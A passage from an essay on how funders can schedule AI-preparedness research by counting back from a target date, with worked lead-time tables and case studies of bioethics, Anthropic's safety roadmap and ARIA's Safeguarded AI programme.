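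But people can make use of a field long before it reaches every medical school. One of the early bioethics institutes opened in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars within three years. When government commissions and courts later needed advice, bioethicists were the established experts. In 1983, only about 4% of larger hospitals in a survey had an ethics committee. A presidential commission then published a model law for setting them up, and by 1985 about 60% of hospitals had one. Anyone founding a field to prepare for AI should probably measure lead time up to the first competent group of experts, which may take only a few years, and hope that demand then makes the field grow.

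Bioethics is a favourable example, since Open Philanthropy thinks its early funders were lucky to have such a large effect. Neoliberalism took decades of investment in academic work and spreading its ideas. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology grew very slowly, perhaps because their advocates appealed to the public before doing much technical work and disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields. A new field that rushes its publicity to meet an early date could take longer to develop.

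### When one thread needs another's result

Suppose people can trust AI to finish the theory only after the test suite is ready to check its work. The suite takes two years and the theory another two, so the theory will now be finished in four years at the earliest.

To schedule the work, the funder chooses a target date and counts back from it, beginning with the last step:

latest finish = the target date, or the latest start of the first thread that needs the result

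latest start = latest finish − lead time

The table does this for a target of December 2032, six years away. On the main timeline, there is an even chance that the anchor date won't have arrived by then.

| Thread | Must finish by | Lead time | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, AI finishes it | December 2032 | 2 years | December 2030 |
| Test suite | December 2030 | 2 years | December 2028 |
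| Pandemic defences | December 2032 | 4 years | December 2028 |
| Question about the world after superintelligence | December 2032 | 2 years | December 2030 |
| Theory, people only | December 2032 | 10 years | December 2022 |

The schedule in the last row is already impossible. The suite could have waited until December 2030 if nothing depended on it, but the theory does, so the suite must start two years earlier. The funder can still wait for the lower price in December 2028, but any delay beyond that will also delay the theory. If the target is December 2030, the suite has to start today.

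Counting back gives the latest possible start, which may not be the best one. If the suite starts now, the theory can be ready in four years, with a 65% chance of being in time if the handover works. If the suite waits, the theory takes six years and the chance falls to 50%. With an even chance that the handover works, waiting loses 0.15 on the suite and 0.075 on the theory. To make up for that loss, the 0.75 units that waiting frees would have to go to work that scores at least 0.30.

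On the main timeline, pandemic defences score far more than that, so the suite should still wait. On the earlier timeline, the savings must fund work that scores at least 0.33 for waiting to be worthwhile. The rushed defences score almost exactly that, so it makes no real difference whether the suite waits. If a second thread, such as the theory, also needed the suite, the funder should start building it now.

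Splitting a thread is often cheaper than bringing all of it forward. If the theory needs only a fifth of the suite, the funder can build that fifth now for 0.20 units and the rest in two years for another 0.20. The theory can still be ready in four years, and the suite costs 0.40 units instead of 1.

Long chains are easy to overlook when each step is planned separately. Suppose the suite needs specialists who haven't begun their doctorates. The chain then takes 5.6 + 2 + 2 = 9.6 years, and even if the handover were certain to work, the theory would have only about a 30% chance of being ready in time on the main timeline and 5% on the earlier one. Hiring people who already have most of the skills would shorten the chain far more than speeding up the theory would.

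### How a published roadmap orders its goals

Some agendas sort safety research into categories without putting it in order. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) drew up research priorities in *The Singapore Consensus* with the help of more than 100 conference participants from 11 countries. They divide the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems once they are in use. A funder can use these categories to look for neglected subjects, but not to decide which subjects can wait two years.

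Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) has both dates and an anchor. Anthropic thinks that, as soon as early 2027, its AI could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. It expects to have met most of its goals by then. These were the dated goals in October 2026:

| Goal | Target date |
|---|---|
| Propose how governments can support independent evaluators working inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 |
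| Investigate attacks with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 |
| Keep records of all critical AI development inside the company and have AI check them | 1 January 2027 |
| Propose ways to influence the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 |
| Make a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 |

All five goals are due within nine months. This resembles the earlier timeline, on which only short threads have a good chance of finishing in time. The comparison is imperfect because the roadmap covers only some of Anthropic's highest priorities, and the company may well be doing longer research too. The last goal is due some months after the earliest date Anthropic considers plausible for automated research, and Anthropic doesn't list it among what it expects to have finished by that date.

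In May 2026, Anthropic postponed part of a study of how to do its research on isolated computer networks, which would be very hard to attack. It wanted the staff for the broader security improvements, and it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. The lead time was probably too long for the anchor date. Anthropic kept the study going, though, and by October it had built prototypes and looked into which systems would take longest to change. Looking for the slowest systems is a sensible start to scheduling backwards, because an isolated network can't operate until its slowest essential part is ready.

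Anthropic automated some of its testing without waiting for better AI, as the worked example would recommend. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company decided in February to develop an automated way of finding gaps in the safeguards that stop people using its models to make biological or chemical weapons. It finished in October, almost three months early. The automated system beat the best entry from people competing for rewards in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one to two days, while the competitions had taken weeks to months.

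This supports the assumption that AI makes software-heavy testing cheaper, although Anthropic gives no costs. Anthropic was also right not to wait, because its best models can already give people significant help with such weapons, so the anchor date for this danger has passed.

The roadmap's weakest part is alignment. In October Anthropic retired its only alignment goal, which included checking training data against its published principles for Claude. The company had met some parts of the goal, but the data check turned up nothing its existing reviews had missed. It is now considering which goals would be most effective and has set no new date. Better scheduling can't solve this problem, because planning back from a deadline requires knowing what work has to be done.

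Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has changed its plans for much the same reason that the question about the world after superintelligence scores so low. ARIA runs a programme to develop AI with mathematical guarantees of safety. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, it had planned to give a non-profit organisation £18 million to develop the necessary machine learning. ARIA cancelled this part of the programme shortly before applications closed because, according to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, had come to expect many of the capabilities "to come online soon by default".

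ARIA decided to expand its tools for mathematically checking software, hardware and the work of AI agents. It therefore gave up work that AI companies would probably do anyway and put more effort into tools that people will need when AI does the research. The change wasted some effort because ARIA had already funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals.

### Adjusting the scores

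The threads won't be equally valuable, so if one would do three times as much good as another, the funder should multiply its score by three. The question about the world after superintelligence would have to be about eight times as valuable as pandemic defences to match their score on the main timeline, and between five and six times as valuable on the earlier one. A theory may also turn out to be wrong even if theorists finish it in time, so the funder should reduce its score further, which isn't necessary for respirators.

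Respirators that come late could still help in a later pandemic, provided people remain in charge. If defences keep half their value when they come late, they score 0.825 when started now and 0.75 when started in two years. Waiting then loses half as much value as before, which weakens the case for starting with the defences.

People's skills can matter more than any of the differences in the tables. Suppose a theorist would be only a fifth as productive as a specialist at preparing pandemic defences. On the main timeline, the theorist's score for pandemic work is 0.65 / 5 = 0.13, well below the 0.30 for theory. On the earlier timeline, both scores are 0.05. Retraining might raise the theorist's score for pandemic work, but it would also add to the lead time.

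Finally, the funder has to consider what others will do. If there is a 50% chance that the government will buy the respirators anyway, the score for paying for them falls from 0.65 to about 0.33, hardly more than the theory's 0.30. If many funders use the same table, all of them will start with pandemic defences, and the last will add much less than the first. Funders should find out what the others are paying for before they choose.
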